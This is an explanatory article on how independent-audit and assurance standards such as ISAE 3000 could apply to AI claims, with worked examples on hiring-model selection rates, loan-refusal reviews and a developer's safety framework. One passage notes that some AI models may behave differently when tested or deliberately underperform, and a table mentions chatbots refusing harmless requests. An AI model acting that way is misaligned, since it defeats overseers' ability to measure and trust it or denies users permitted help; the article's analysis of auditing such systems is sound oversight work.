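# Audit evidence, assurance levels and audit opinions applied to AI systems

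## How an independent audit produces an opinion

In accounting, an independent person or firm conducts an audit by gathering evidence about a claim and then signing an opinion on whether the claim holds. The profession developed this method for company accounts, where the procedure has long been settled, and later applied it to other subjects, such as greenhouse gas emissions and compliance with laws. Lawmakers now also ask for audits of artificial intelligence (AI). New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires an independent "bias audit" of automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that most such laws and proposals do not specify how to carry out the audit.

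An independent audit is a type of assurance engagement. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international standards for these engagements, and its *Supplement to the Handbook of International Quality Control, Auditing, Review, Other Assurance* (2022) contains the common framework. Under that framework, someone produces information by measuring a subject against criteria. An independent person or firm, called the practitioner, then collects enough good evidence to express a conclusion about that information, so that other people can have more confidence in it.

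### Why outsiders want an opinion

Dephta Furniture, a fictional company with 15 full-time staff, is the running example in the International Federation of Accountants' *Guide to Using ISAs in the Audits of Small- and Medium-Sized Entities* (2018). Dephta owes its bank about 123,000 in an invented currency. A family friend who put up much of the capital holds 20% of the shares. The managing director's sister holds 15%, takes no part in the business and relies entirely on her father and brother to look after her interests. The bank, the friend and the sister all depend on the annual accounts, but none of them is in a position to check the company's timber stock in person.

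The people who run the company have reasons to distort the figures. The managing director, Suraj Dephta, resents income tax and presses the finance manager to set aside more than enough for future bills, which lowers the reported profit. The bank's loan terms create an incentive to report a higher profit, because a poor result could put the company in default. Sales staff earn a 15% commission on each sale. These incentives can bias the figures even if nobody is dishonest, and a reader of the finished accounts cannot tell which had the greater effect.

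An employer who buys a CV-screening model is in roughly the same position as Dephta's bank. The vendor says the model is fair, but the employer has usually seen neither the training data nor the tests. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, describes a field full of such claims, with no consistent way for an independent party to weigh them against evidence and issue a defensible opinion. Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells AI audits and so has a commercial interest in that diagnosis. Lam and all of Lam's co-authors, including Brown, also list BABL AI as an affiliation, so the two works are not independent sources.

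### The parties, the subject and the criteria

The IAASB distinguishes five roles. The responsible party is accountable for what is being examined. In the example this is Dephta's management, and for AI it is usually the developer or vendor. The measurer or evaluator applies the criteria and produces the figures. The engaging party agrees the terms of the work with the practitioner. The practitioner examines the evidence and signs the report. The intended users, such as the bank and the shareholders, use the result to help make decisions.

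One organisation may fill several of these roles. Dephta's management is both responsible party and measurer, since its own finance staff prepare the accounts. Brown outlines a different arrangement for AI, in which a developer is the responsible party, a specialist technical firm is the measurer, and a regulator or corporate customer both commissions the engagement and uses the report. Most of the limits apply to the practitioner, who can never be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user. The responsible party may be one of the intended users but not the only one. It may also hire the practitioner, as it normally does in financial audits, which is why the profession focuses so much on independence rules.

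The practitioner examines both Dephta's actual finances, which are the subject matter, and the financial statements that report them. Dephta produces the statements by measuring its finances according to the International Financial Reporting Standards, which are the criteria. A misstatement is a difference between those statements and what a correct application of the criteria would have produced. *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2015), a national edition of the international standard ISAE 3000, defines misstatements to include both deliberate and accidental differences, including omissions.

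For the CV-screening model, the subject matter might be the model's decisions about applicants. The criteria might be a rule for calculating selection rates and a maximum permitted difference between groups, and the vendor's claim would be that the model stays within that maximum. A mistake by the model is therefore different from a misstatement by the vendor. A vendor that reports a 2% error rate when the criteria yield 4% has made a misstatement, but one that correctly measures and reports a 10% error rate has not, even though its model is much worse. A general-purpose model fits this scheme less well because people use it for tasks that its developer never specified, and no single claim covers all its uses.

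### One audit from start to finish

The auditor first decides whether to take the job. The firm lists the risk factors, confirms that it is independent of the client and sets the terms in an engagement letter. For any assurance engagement, the IAASB also wants the practitioner to expect that the necessary evidence will be obtainable and that users will have access to the criteria. Under ISAE 3000, if a client wants to limit the work so much that the practitioner expects to be unable to reach a conclusion, the practitioner must decline unless the law compels acceptance. An auditor might therefore have to decline an engagement with an AI developer that offers too little access to its model.

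The next step is to establish the criteria. This takes Dephta's auditor little work because the accounting standards already exist and the bank can look them up. But for AI systems, someone must often write criteria precise enough to test.

The auditor then sets materiality, the size of error that could change a user's decision. Dephta's auditors added a management bonus of 70,000 back to pre-tax profit, took 5% of the total and settled on 10,000. (The year's accounts show a pre-tax profit of 126,474, so the exact product is about 9,800.)

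The team then asks where a material error could arise. It meets in early December, before the financial year ends, and its members are told to set aside any belief that the managers are honest. They note that stock controls were poor the year before and that internet sales have reached 12% of revenue and strained the company's systems. Management has a tax motive to understate profit, the senior salesman lives expensively, and the company might breach its loan terms. The team uses this list to guide its later work, which aims to reduce audit risk, the chance of giving a clean opinion on accounts that are materially wrong.

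Auditors follow the list as they gather evidence. They inspect documents, watch procedures in operation, redo calculations, ask outsiders for confirmation and question staff. They usually test a sample of items and use it to estimate the errors in the rest. The evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. At Dephta, for example, some customers had owed money for more than 90 days. Suraj assured the auditors that these customers would pay, and cited a customer's confirmation of the balance. A confirmation is good evidence that a debt exists but weak evidence that it will be paid. The auditors checked bank receipts since the year's end, found no payment and judged collection unlikely.

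By mid-February the team had three errors on its summary sheet:

- A new clerk had made mistakes in valuing the stock, which understated profit by 19,000.
- The company had paid 4,800 of Suraj's personal expenses, including the servicing of a Mercedes, which understated profit by the same amount.
- The overdue account overstated profit by 12,000.

The net effect was an understatement of 11,800, above the 10,000 threshold. The stock error and the bad debt each exceeded the threshold alone, so the auditors could take little reassurance from the fact that they partly cancelled out. The 4,800 in private bills that a director had charged to the company was well below the threshold, but it led to extra work. The director may have done the same elsewhere, and the auditors had to consider whether this was fraud. IFAC tells auditors to ask management to correct every error that is more than trivial,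 and Dephta's management corrected all three.

The last step is the signed report. Since no known error remained, the auditor could give a clean opinion, which normally states that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position and results. If management had refused to make the corrections, the auditor would have had to consider a modified opinion, which warns readers that something is wrong or that the auditor could not determine whether it was. An opinion in this positive form expresses reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence. Practitioners also offer limited assurance, which rests on less work and states only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest a material misstatement. At either level, when the subject is a process, the IAASB normally confines the conclusion to the period examined, and the practitioner offers no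 view on whether the process will keep working. This is a serious limit for AI systems that their vendors update every few weeks.

### Who does the measuring

Dephta's audit was an attestation engagement, in which the company measured its own finances and made a claim, and the auditor checked the claim. In a direct engagement, the practitioner measures the subject and reports the result with a conclusion on it. ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, gives an American example in which the auditor reports directly on whether a company kept effective control over its financial reporting. A company cannot later turn a direct engagement into an attestation engagement by signing a statement that adopts the auditor's figures.

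A direct engagement requires no less work than an attestation engagement. For example, a practitioner measuring a factory's greenhouse gas emissions would calibrate the monitors or test someone else's calibration, while someone who was only compiling the figures would use the monitor readings without checking them.

Most practitioners nevertheless prefer attestation. ICAEW reasons that managers run the business and should be able to state how it stands. Their written description also sets the scope, so a reader of a report on a company's controls knows which controls the auditor covered. Direct engagements also raise a concern about independence, since an auditor who produces a number and then vouches for it is checking their own work. Many practitioners are cautious about such engagements unless a law requires them. The IAASB replies that the practitioner remains independent of the company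 and of the thing measured, but concedes that they are not independent of the resulting information. ISAE 3000 contains requirements only for attestation engagements, and practitioners must adapt them for direct ones.

AI auditors face the same choice. Lam and colleagues distinguish "direct assessment", in which the auditor tests the system, from "indirect verification", in which the developer tests it and the auditor examines how well it did so. Their own procedure uses indirect verification because it is cheaper when the developer already has an internal audit team and because it keeps the auditor at a critical distance from the tests. They accept that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping.

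That last point probably matters more for AI than for accounts. Accounting standards set most of what Dephta must disclose, but a developer that tests its own model also chooses the test questions, the settings and which results to publish. Its claim can be accurate and still leave out the tests that mattered, unless the criteria require it to report the rest. In an attestation engagement, the auditor can do more than read documents. Repeating the client's procedure is a standard way of obtaining evidence, so the auditor can rerun a sample of the developer's tests while the claim remains the developer's own.

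### Which standards govern what

The subject of the engagement decides which international standards apply.

| Standards | Work they govern | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) | Audits of historical financial information, such as Dephta's accounts | An opinion with reasonable assurance |
| International Standards on Review Engagements (ISREs) | Lighter reviews of the same information | A conclusion with limited assurance |
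| International Standards on Assurance Engagements (ISAEs), chiefly ISAE 3000 | Assurance on any other subject | A conclusion at either level |
| International Standards on Related Services (ISRSs) | Agreed-upon procedures and compilations | Findings or compiled information, without assurance |

Auditors of small companies now have the option of a simpler standard that still aims at reasonable assurance. It came out in December 2023 and applies to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, according to *International Standard on Auditing for Audits of Financial Statements of Less Complex Entities*, a presentation from Pakistan's institute of chartered accountants (ICAP).

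Assurance of AI systems falls under ISAE 3000 because their behaviour is not historical financial information. Brown reports that the European Union used this standard as its benchmark when it wrote the rules for compulsory audits of very large online platforms. Practitioners who are not accountants can use ISAE 3000 if they follow rules on ethics and quality control at least as demanding as those for accountants.

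The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issues separate attestation standards for the United States. They cover SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant reports on a service provider's controls over security and up to four related areas. Brown calls these standards substantively equivalent to ISAE 3000, but their vocabulary differs and can mislead. According to CAMICO, an insurer of American accounting firms, an attestation engagement can be an examination, a review or a set of agreed-upon procedures. An examination gives reasonable assurance. In agreed-upon procedures, the accountant carries out steps agreed with the client and lists the findings without an overall conclusion, and the IAASB does not count this as assurance. A buyer who receives an "attestation report" from an American AI vendor should therefore check whether it contains an opinion.

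### Three products sold as an "AI audit"

Practitioners who work under the international standards must not use the words "audit" or "assurance" in a report to present other work as assurance. The AI field has no general rule like this. Lam and colleagues found writers using "audit" for journalists' tests of systems without inside access, developers' own checks before launch, and examinations by outside teams with no safeguards against conflicts of interest. A customer who asks a vendor for its audit may therefore receive a report on any of these three kinds of work.

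In a technical evaluation, engineers run the CV-screening model on a set of test applications and report the selection rate for each group. The measurement may be very good, but the engineers may work for the vendor, and nobody has to conclude whether the measurement supports what the vendor tells its customers.

Another is a management-system certificate. The main standard for these in AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation governs its AI work through policies, risk management and documentation. A certificate means that the organisation's management system meets those requirements. Brown points out that a company with excellent governance documents can still deploy a hiring model that produces biased results, and that an audit of its management system will not catch the bias.

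An assurance report starts from a specific claim. The practitioner tests the evidence for that claim, which may include the engineers' evaluation, and signs a conclusion for people outside the company. The claim can be about the model's behaviour or about a process, such as whether the vendor carried out a risk assessment, so a genuine assurance report may involve no test of the model. ISAE 3000 requires the practitioner to identify the information examined and the criteria applied, and a customer can learn more about what the practitioner checked from those parts of the report than from its title.

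## Turning an AI claim into something an auditor can test

A practitioner must judge whether the criteria are suitable before accepting an engagement. ISAE 3000, in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition, lists five characteristics that suitable criteria must have. If the criteria lack them and the client will not change them, the practitioner must decline the engagement unless the law requires it. In that case, the report must not mention ISAE 3000. A practitioner who finds the flaw after starting must consider withdrawing, and one who continues cannot give a clean conclusion.

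The AI claims in this table are invented, and each fails one of the five tests.

| Test | What it requires | An AI claim that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The resulting information helps the intended users decide | A vendor quotes a bar-exam score to a retailer that wants a model to sort customer complaints |
| Completeness | The information omits nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions | A developer reports how many dangerous requests its chatbot refuses, but not how many harmless ones |
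| Reliability | Different practitioners in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent results | Reviewers rate answers as "high quality" without a scoring guide |
| Neutrality | The information is free from bias | A developer runs a test ten times and reports the best score |
| Understandability | The intended users can understand the information | A vendor gives hospital managers a "calibration error of 0.03" and no explanation |

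Vague descriptions of what people expect are not suitable criteria, so an auditor cannot test a chatbot against a policy that it should be "appropriately cautious". The auditor decides how much weight to give each characteristic of suitable criteria in a given engagement. Criteria that suit a regulator may not suit a wider audience.

### Rewriting "our hiring model is fair"

Brown gives "the system is fair" as an example of a claim that nobody can audit, and replaces it with the auditable claim that the system's selection rates are balanced across demographic groups within a defined tolerance, as measured against a named standard. Turning the first claim into the second takes a series of decisions, and the vendor of a CV-screening model could get several of them wrong.

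The vendor first needs a metric. Fairness could mean that the model selects people from each group at similar rates, or that it makes similar numbers of mistakes about qualified people in each group. Lam and colleagues note that experts disagree about which computational definition to use. New York City's law on hiring tools uses the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Suppose that in the first half of 2026 the model screened 2,600 men and put 780 forward (30%), and screened 2,400 women and put 624 forward (26%). The impact ratio for women is 26/30, or about 0.87.

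The ratio depends on what counts as being selected. The criteria that Lam and colleagues wrote for the New York law require the vendor to justify its choice of measure, such as interview rates or hiring rates. Hiring rates also reflect what managers did after they saw the model's output. An employer who raises the cut-off score may also change the ratio, so Lam and colleagues require the vendor to disclose every setting that affects the outcome and the settings it used in the analysis. They also want data from within a year of the analysis, and a new analysis after a major update.

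The choice of groups can hide a problem. Suppose 120 of the women are Hispanic and the model put forward 27 of them (22.5%). It put forward 32% of white men, the highest rate for any combination of sex and ethnicity. The ratio of the two rates is 0.70, but a vendor that compared only men and women would have reported 0.87. Lam and colleagues require results for every combination of sex and ethnicity. A vendor may leave a group out of the ratios if the group makes up less than 2% of the sample, but must justify this and still disclose the group's size and selection rate.

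The last decision is how large a gap to tolerate. Under the criteria by Lam and colleagues, if a group's ratio is below 0.8, the vendor must explain why the group is at a disadvantage. Using 0.8 as a pass mark is a separate choice, and a lenient one in this example. The ratio for women is 0.87, which would pass, but the significance test that Lam and colleagues prescribe for samples of this size gives a z-score of about 3.1. If the model's true selection rates were equal, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 times. A vendor could choose the more favorable of the two measures after seeing the results, so neutrality requires it to commit to one beforehand.

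The claim might now read as follows:

> Version 4.2 of the model, at its default settings, screened applicants for interview from January 1 to June 30, 2026. For each sex, each ethnicity, and each combination of the two that made up at least 2% of applicants, the selection rate (the share of applicants put forward for interview) was at least 0.8 times the highest rate among groups of the same type. The rates cover every application screened in the period. An annex gives the size and selection rate of every group, the number of applicants whose group is unknown, and the significance tests.

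An auditor could test this version against figures like those above, which could never have disproved the original claim. On those figures it is false, because Hispanic women made up 2.4% of applicants and had a ratio of 0.70.

Even a true version of the claim would not establish that the model is fair. A model that picked applicants at random would probably meet the limit but be useless to the employer, and a model could meet it while wrongly rejecting more of the qualified applicants from one group than from another. ISAE 3000 permits an engagement on a single aspect of a subject when suitable criteria exist only for that aspect, though the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the rest. An accurate title for this assurance report would refer to selection rates and omit the word "fair".

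### Established and specially developed criteria

The accounting standards in Dephta's audit are what ISAE 3000 calls established criteria, which are criteria in law or regulation, or issued by a recognised body of experts after a transparent process. A practitioner may presume that established criteria are suitable unless something indicates otherwise. For criteria issued by experts, this presumption applies only if they are relevant to what the users need to know.

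Criteria can also come from a journal article, a commercial product or a private group, or the parties may design them for one engagement. These criteria are not presumed suitable, so the practitioner has to assess them. Criteria designed for the engagement are unsuitable if the resulting information or report would mislead its intended users. Ideally, those users or whoever commissioned the work will acknowledge that the criteria suit the users' purposes. Without that acknowledgement, the practitioner may have to check the criteria further and tell readers more about them.

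According to Brown, most criteria in AI auditing are still specially developed, because bias metrics vary with the use, the community and the law, and safety criteria for generative systems are not yet standardised. Bourgon (2023), in a notice in the German journal *Betriebs-Berater*, gives the more basic reason that AI systems are typically one-offs, shaped by how people build, train and use them. Two furniture companies, by contrast, can both value their timber under the same rule.

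A law does not necessarily supply all the criteria an auditor needs. New York's law requires auditors to calculate impact ratios but sets no minimum ratio, and an employer can comply even if its tool does badly. Lam and colleagues had to derive the rest of their criteria from the legal text and their own experience of bias testing.

### Criteria that auditors can already use

Lam and colleagues call their method a "criterion audit". They define audit criteria as verifiable or observable conditions, all of which a system must meet, and want them precise enough for an auditor to form an unambiguous opinion on each. Their New York set has 14 criteria, of which eight concern the impact analysis, three governance and three the vendor's risk assessment. The law explicitly requires only the impact analysis, but Lam and colleagues argue that an auditor cannot vouch for the analysis's rigour without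 knowing who in the company is accountable for bias and which risks the company looked for. One sub-criterion requires the accountable person or committee to have influence over product changes.

The vendor submits documents against each criterion. The auditor then verifies them, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation, and publishes whether the vendor met each criterion. But many of the sub-criteria ask for a "justification" or an "appropriate" choice, and two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether a vendor has justified a ratio of 0.7. This makes the audit less reliable and allows what Lam and colleagues call opinion shopping, in which a company looks for the auditor with the easiest audit. They say that little or nothing currently prevents auditors from competing by offering easier audits.

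One of the two German schemes that accountants can use is IDW PS 861, an auditing standard issued in March 2023 by the institute of public auditors, the IDW. According to Rödl & Partner's *The EU AI Act in conjunction with IDW PS 861* (2024), reports under the standard are based on ISAE 3000, and the audit assesses areas such as ethical and legal requirements, traceability, IT security and performance. The auditor concentrates on management's description of the system and the accompanying statement. The assessment areas are broad. "Performance", for example, does not set an acceptable error rate, so the auditor and the company must still find one, probably in the company's own description.

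The other German scheme is the *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021), from the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). It sets a baseline level of security for AI services in the cloud and supplements C5, the agency's general catalogue for cloud services. For example, one C5 criterion requires a provider to manage risks systematically, and an AIC4 criterion adds that the provider must consider attacks specific to AI when doing so.

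AIC4 also has criteria on bias, but they give a buyer of the CV-screening model little assurance that it treats applicants fairly. BSI's explanatory page, *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, limits them to bias that affects information security, because the agency has no mandate to make statements on ethical questions. The model could therefore treat Hispanic women badly without breaching any of them. The explainability criteria are weak for a different reason, which is that the provider's own decisions largely shape their content. The provider analyses how much explanation its service needs and then takes measures to match. BSI acknowledges this, so it wants the audit report to document the need, the measures and their limits.

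AIC4 remains voluntary and has no certification procedure. BSI neither chooses the auditors nor reviews their reports, and it has decided not to update the current version of AIC4 while international work on test criteria continues. It has, however, replaced the 2020 edition of C5, the catalogue AIC4 supplements, with C5:2026, as heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* reports. Auditors still offer both German schemes, and KPMG's *IT Assurance and Attestation* lists audits under IDW PS 861 and ISAE 3000 reports on AIC4. BSI's newer work covers individual sectors, and usd AG's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* describes a catalogue for finance that turns the abstract requirements of the EU AI Act into a practical testing framework.

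### An attempt at criteria for any AI system

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) sets out criteria intended to work across organisations. An assessor interviews people in six roles, from executives to members of the affected community, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then scores the process and outcome of each stage of the system's life separately, on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". These scores lead to one of four grades for the whole system. A university centre sponsored by the accounting firm PwC provided part of the funding.

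The researchers tried the method on two systems. One was a large private firm's tool for tagging business documents. The firm had already shut it down, and the researchers interviewed four of its employees. The other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing, and seven people took part. The researchers also gave a ten-minute presentation to six practitioners from finance, the car industry and a non-profit, and asked for their views.

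The interviews did uncover faults. Business leaders had pushed ahead with the tagging tool on little evidence that it was feasible, and a designer said the team was "building something that no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people downstream but had no way to find out.

This is early evidence, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They developed the scale partly from the first pilot and then applied it themselves. They collected no performance records, data or documentation from either system, so the half of the scale that concerns outcomes is largely untested. Most of the six experts thought the method sound, but three warned that assessors' skills or inconsistent judgements could cause errors. The wording of the criteria supports their concern. In one category, a "basic" system aligns with "some" existing best practices and an "intermediate"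 one with "most". Criteria broad enough to cover both document tags and housing will tend to leave the assessor to judge which level applies. One expert repeatedly called the framework too high-level, and another found it less applicable to general-purpose AI.

### Whether criteria are the main thing missing

Brown argues that AI assurance does not need a new profession. A financial audit works because of how it connects a claim, the evidence and an independent opinion, and the claim does not have to be about money. ISAE 3000 already covers independence, evidence and reporting. Brown's main example is the European Union's platform audits, where, in Brown's account, the audit firms handled questions about procedure but had few criteria for how algorithms behave. Brown concludes that effort spent on redesigning the profession is wasted and should go into criteria, and sees a risk of the same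 waste in Virginia, which in April 2026 ordered a study of "independent verification organizations" for AI, with a report due by November 1.

The hiring example supports much of this. All the difficulty was in choosing the metric, groups and tolerance, and once the vendor had fixed them, the audit was fairly ordinary. Brown notes that environmental, cybersecurity and sustainability assurance all needed similar work on methods before they matured.

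Besides the missing criteria, Brown lists two other gaps, a lack of guidance on systems whose outputs vary from run to run and a lack of practitioners who understand both assurance and AI. Kim and colleagues found another obstacle. One of their experts could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, and better criteria alone would not change that.

Engineers can work out how to calculate an impact ratio, but someone with authority has to decide that 0.8 is good enough, or that selection rates matter more than error rates. BSI declined to make that kind of decision. A recognised body would have to set the criteria through an open process before auditors could presume them suitable, and Lam and colleagues warn that companies may capture the standard-setting to suit their own interests. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, however,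 argues that a structured, risk-based audit can be effective even before the official standard for audits under the EU AI Act arrives. That is probably right for a narrow claim, provided the auditor takes on the extra work of defending the criteria.

### A developer audited against its own safety framework

A hypothetical company builds some of the most capable general-purpose models and has published a safety framework. In it, the company promises to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards before release if the score exceeds 50%. It hires an auditor to report on whether it kept to the framework. The company wrote the criteria the auditor uses and can amend them.

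ISAE 3000 does not rule this out, since it allows criteria that the parties design for one engagement. But it directs the practitioner to consider who selected the criteria and how much room for bias there is in applying them. It also treats an engagement as more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped select the criteria, and here they did not. The company could have picked 50% because it expected its next model to score 40%. It could also have left out cyberattacks because its models are good at them. The framework is therefore not a neutral or complete measure of safety.

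The company's power to amend its own framework makes this worse. Suppose its next model scores 60% in May, the company raises the threshold for new safeguards to 70% in June, and it releases the model in July without adding any. An auditor who applied the framework in force on the release date would find full compliance.

There is a good reply to these objections. The auditor was asked whether the company kept its promises, and readers can look up those promises. The auditor's answer is useful because outsiders cannot see whether the tests took place before release or whether someone overrode the results. An expert in the study by Kim and colleagues similarly said that assessing a system against its owner's goals motivates the organisation to improve. The neutrality objection is also much weaker against this narrower claim, because a lenient threshold makes the promise less valuable but does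 not bias the answer to whether the company kept it.

The reply holds only if the claim stays that narrow. The framework has to be specific, because no result would clearly breach a promise of "adequate safeguards". The claim should name the framework's version and date. The report should list every amendment made during the period and also give the result under the earlier text. In the example, readers would then learn that the model failed under the May terms but passed under the July terms. If the company changed the framework halfway through the audit and wanted the auditor to switch to the new version, ISAE 3000 would allow the auditor to agree to the change only with a reasonable justification. The auditor also could not disregard evidence obtained before the change.

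A harder problem is that customers and journalists may well take "audited against its safety framework" to mean that the model is safe. Criteria that produce a misleading report are unsuitable under ISAE 3000, however carefully the auditor applied them. Comparisons between companies would also mislead, because a developer that broke one of ten demanding promises could receive a worse report than a rival that kept three easy ones. This gives every developer a reason to promise less. A regulator or a group of large customers could reduce that incentive by setting minimum contents for the frameworks and requiring developers to get its consent to amendments.

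## Reasonable and limited assurance

Once a vendor has a testable claim, it must agree with the auditor on how sure the auditor has to be before signing. ISAE 3000, in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition, distinguishes reasonable from limited assurance by the risk of passing a materially wrong claim. The auditor must reduce that risk to "an acceptably low level" for reasonable assurance, but can accept a higher risk for limited assurance. In the United States, a reasonable assurance engagement is called an examination and a limited assurance engagement is called a review.

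Neither level corresponds to a percentage. Reasonable assurance falls short of certainty because auditors test selectively, rely on judgement and mostly work with persuasive rather than conclusive evidence. Limited assurance covers a wide range, from raising readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable assurance. Two limited assurance reports on similar claims can therefore rest on very different amounts of work.

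The word "limited" in "limited assurance" describes the auditor's work, though people sometimes take it to mean that the company or its product is of limited quality. A lender with faultless records may choose limited assurance because it is cheaper, and an auditor who finds a material error during a limited engagement has to report it in a modified conclusion. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason.

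### How the work differs

For reasonable assurance, the auditor identifies and assesses the risks of material misstatement, then designs tests to address them. For limited assurance, the auditor only has to identify the areas where a material misstatement is likely to arise and do some work on each.

The two levels also differ in how closely the auditor examines the client's internal controls, the checks meant to keep its information accurate. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must evaluate the design of the relevant controls and establish that the client has put them in place, which requires more than asking staff. An auditor who intends to rely on those controls must also test whether they worked. For limited assurance, the auditor considers how the client prepared the information, and may do so by asking staff.

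Auditors can use the same kinds of procedure for limited and reasonable assurance. A limited assurance engagement relies more on questions to staff and on analytical procedures, in which the auditor compares figures with what they would expect to see. The auditor may examine fewer items, or use quarterly totals where a reasonable assurance engagement would need monthly ones. For limited assurance, the auditor may only need to predict that a figure should rise, whereas for reasonable assurance the prediction must be precise enough to expose a material misstatement.

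If something in a limited assurance engagement suggests that the claim may be materially wrong, the auditor must keep working until they can conclude that it probably isn't, or establish that it is. ISAE 3000 gives the example of criteria that permit a 10% error rate and a test that finds 9%. The result is within the limit, but so close to it that the auditor may need to do more work. A limited engagement may therefore take much longer than the vendor expected.

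Besides wording the conclusion differently, a limited assurance report normally has a longer summary of the auditor's work than a reasonable assurance report, because readers need to know how thoroughly the auditor looked to decide how much weight to give "nothing has come to our attention". The summary must also warn that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) illustrates only the summary's position, structure and general content, and the auditor has to supply the rest.

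### One claim at both levels

Compact describes a fictional lender whose AI system automatically approves some loan applicants, refuses others and flags the rest for staff. Suppose a similar lender advertises that "human reviewers check every automated loan refusal". That claim would be false for the system in Compact, where staff see only the flagged cases, so this lender has added a step in which a reviewer must confirm each refusal before the letter goes out.

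The lender and the auditor agree to count a refusal as checked if, before the lender sent the letter, a reviewer opened the applicant's file and recorded a reason for confirming the decision. From January to June 2026, the lender sent 6,000 refusals and employed four reviewers. The auditor might plan the following work.

| What the auditor wants to know | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
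|---|---|---|
| How the review step works | Question the head of lending and one reviewer, and read the written procedure | Do the same, then try to send a test refusal without a reviewer's approval, and inspect every software change that affected this block |
| Whether a review preceded each refusal | Compare quarterly totals of refusals and reviews, and ask about any gap | Match all 6,000 refusals to review records, and compare the time of each review with the time of the letter |
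| Whether the list of refusals is complete | Compare it with the totals in management's reports | Get a list of letters directly from the mailing contractor and reconcile the two |
| Whether reviewers did more than click | Work out the load (about 12 reviews per reviewer per working day), ask whether that is realistic, and read 25 files | Watch reviewers at work, read several hundred files and have a credit specialist repeat some of the reviews |

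At both levels, the auditor also asks management to confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. If the work turns up no material problem, the reasonable assurance conclusion could read:

> In our opinion, the lender's statement that human reviewers checked every automated loan refusal from January 1 to June 30, 2026 is fairly stated, in all material respects.

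The limited assurance version would be:

> Based on the work described above, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the lender's statement that human reviewers checked every automated loan refusal from January 1 to June 30, 2026 is not fairly stated, in all material respects.

Suppose a software update in March disabled the block for two days, and 180 refusals (3% of the total) went out without review. The reviewers noticed and filled in the missing records a week later. The quarterly totals would still agree, and a random sample of 25 files would have a 47% chance of containing none of the 180. The limited assurance auditor could easily sign a clean conclusion on a false claim after doing everything the standard requires. The reasonable assurance auditor would find all 180 when comparing the times, unless someone had altered the times too, so this auditor would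 also need to find out who can edit the records.

ISAE 3000 allows an auditor to give separate conclusions on different parts of a claim, each at its own level of assurance. The lender's auditor could give reasonable assurance that a timely review record exists for every refusal, and limited assurance that the reasons in those records refer to the applicant's own circumstances. This split would be sensible because the auditor can settle the first point from the logs, while the second requires someone to read the files.

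### Which AI claims can bear reasonable assurance

An auditor can give reasonable assurance on the loan claim because it concerns a finite set of past events that left records, and the auditor can compare records from different sources. The same is true of other claims about controls and records, such as a claim about who had access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) during a given quarter, or whether a developer ran a named test before a release date. Reasonable assurance is also possible for narrow measurements, such as the selection rates of a CV-screening model or a model's error rate on a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring rule.

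An auditor probably cannot give reasonable assurance that "the model will not help anyone build a weapon". People could make an unlimited number of requests, and a failed attempt to get dangerous help shows only that those testers did not succeed with those methods, while more skilled testers might. Some models may also behave differently when tested, or perform below their ability. The claim also covers the future, and auditors normally offer no view on that.

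Financial auditors routinely vouch for the absence of something when they issue a clean opinion, which means that the accounts contain no material misstatement. They can do this because accounts are a bounded document, so the auditor can list the balances and transactions behind them and decide which to test. Nobody has such a list for everything a general-purpose model might do.

ISAE 3000 does not allow limited assurance as a substitute on these claims. If the subject or the criteria are unfit for reasonable assurance, they are also unfit for limited assurance, because doing fewer tests does not make a property measurable. Under the standard, users also need more assurance when a wrong conclusion would have worse consequences for them, and in some cases only reasonable assurance is meaningful. A limited assurance conclusion that a model cannot help with weapons would therefore serve its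 users poorly even if the criteria were sound.

The auditor can still report on a narrower claim. A developer could state that version 4.2 answered 2,000 listed prompts in March 2026 and that no answer met a published definition of dangerous help. An auditor who repeated the test and checked the scoring could give reasonable assurance on that claim. A higher level of assurance would not show how well the 2,000 prompts represent real misuse.

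### AI reports that state their level

Published AI assurance reports that state an assurance level are hard to find. One example is BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* (2024). HackerRank runs coding tests for job candidates, and its system flags those who may have had outside help. The auditors set out to obtain reasonable assurance, and Brown, who signed as lead auditor, gave a positive opinion that HackerRank had prepared its bias testing and results in accordance with the criteria in all material respects. The opinion covers a narrow measurement, and the auditors expressly did not certify the system as "bias-free". BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* uses the same wording for reasonable assurance.

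The label alone is not enough for a reader to judge an audit. BABL AI applied ISAE 3000's guidance on reports only "where applicable", and the standard states that imprecise references to it may mislead. HackerRank had no self-declared data on race or sex, so it inferred both from names. The auditors flagged this in a note but did not change their opinion.

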